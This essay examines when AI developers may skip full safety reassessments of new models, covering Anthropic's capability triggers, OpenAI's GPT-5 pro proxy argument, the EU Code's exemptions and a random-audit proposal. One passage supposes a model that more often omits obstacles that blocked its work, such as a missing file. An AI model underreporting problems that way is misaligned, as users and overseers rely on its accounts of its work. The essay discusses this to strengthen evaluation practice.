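How well it works depends on what counts as an analysis. The Sonnet 5 system card contains several short discussions of how the model affects earlier assessments. If discussions like these count, each release could raise the threshold for the next without a full assessment until the next Risk Report. Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether a model is significantly more capable. Version 3.1 also allows the company to analyse similar models together in a Risk Report if it justifies the grouping.

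Unreleased models can raise the threshold too. The August report covered "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release and that Axios describes as apparently more powerful than Mythos. A public model only slightly better than Model 2 would not trigger an analysis under either wording, even though it would be the most capable model ever available to outsiders.

Both triggers depend only on capability, so a model with the same abilities as its predecessor but worse tendencies would not meet either. Anthropic may still choose to publish an analysis, as it did for Sonnet 5, and the regular Risk Reports cover released models whether or not they met the trigger.

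### A comparison at OpenAI

In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI judged the safety results for gpt-5-thinking to be strong proxies for gpt-5-thinking-pro and did not repeat the evaluations. The pro version is the same model with more computing power for each answer, which it uses to pursue several lines of reasoning in parallel.

Because the weights are identical, one can reasonably expect similar tendencies, such as how readily the model refuses a harmful request. The argument is weaker for dangerous abilities. If a model solves a difficult task in 30% of single attempts, a system that makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a correct one will solve it 94% of the time. Real systems choose less reliably, but the extra computing power is meant to improve answers. Under the EU's Code, increasing the computing power at the time of use is one of the listed changes that can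 require an updated Model Report.

When the weights change, the claim that the new model has similar tendencies to the old one needs separate evidence. For example, a new model might score about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests but, in two of them, more often fail to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file.

A developer who reported only an average over all the tests might call the two models equal. Readers would then miss a change that could matter a lot to anyone who relies on the model's account of its work. If the developer reduced the omissions by adding instructions to one of its products, a company using the new model without those instructions couldn't assume that it omits no more than the old one.

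### How much testing is proportionate

The first argument for lighter testing is that expertise is scarce. The Code's chairs wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years. The Code even allows for cases where a developer searches for a qualified outside evaluator and can't find one. If every compressed copy needed a full evaluation, the few available experts would have less time for the models most likely to pose new dangers.

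The European Commission's Code includes a principle of proportionality, under which developers don't have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Anthropic similarly argues that it may omit demanding work, such as trials with human participants, when the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. That argument is convincing for Sonnet 5 and AI research, because Anthropic had already assessed a much stronger model and would probably have learned little from another staff survey.

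Developers reason in a circle when they use cheap tests to decide that expensive ones are unnecessary. Cheap tests are least informative when models reach the top of the scale or score about the same, as happened with Opus 5 in biology. Close scores are therefore a reason for further testing, but a rule based on similarity can lead developers to reduce it.

A weaker model can also reach many more people. Anthropic offered Sonnet 5 to the general public at a lower price than its Opus models, but gave only selected organisations access to Mythos 5. An assessment of Mythos 5 can put an upper limit on what Sonnet 5 can do, but not on how often people will misuse it. Anthropic tries to limit misuse partly through filters, which it has to test on the new model and in the products where people will use that model.

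The Code's exemptions also exclude some of the people best placed to notice a bad comparison. Outside evaluators lose their role in the assessment and their right to free access after release, and the public may lose the summary. That leaves the AI Office to check the developer's reasoning, largely from the developer's own report. METR's criticism of the case for Claude Opus 4.6 shows why a second opinion is useful.

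Regular full reviews can catch some of what comparisons miss. Many of the problems that Anthropic disclosed in August, for example, would not have shown up in a comparison of two models' scores. Zvi, who was at first sceptical of the company's Risk Reports, found some of the disclosures "rather alarming" but came away with a moderately better view of the company, provided that it hadn't left out anything worse.

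Developers could choose some exempted releases at random for a full external evaluation and still keep most of the savings. Suppose each release has a one-in-five chance of being chosen, and a full evaluation would certainly find a fault that all the releases share. The chance of missing the fault would fall to about 11% after ten releases, at roughly a fifth of the cost of evaluating every release in full. Developers would also have a reason to prepare every comparison carefully, because they wouldn't know in advance which ones the evaluators would check.
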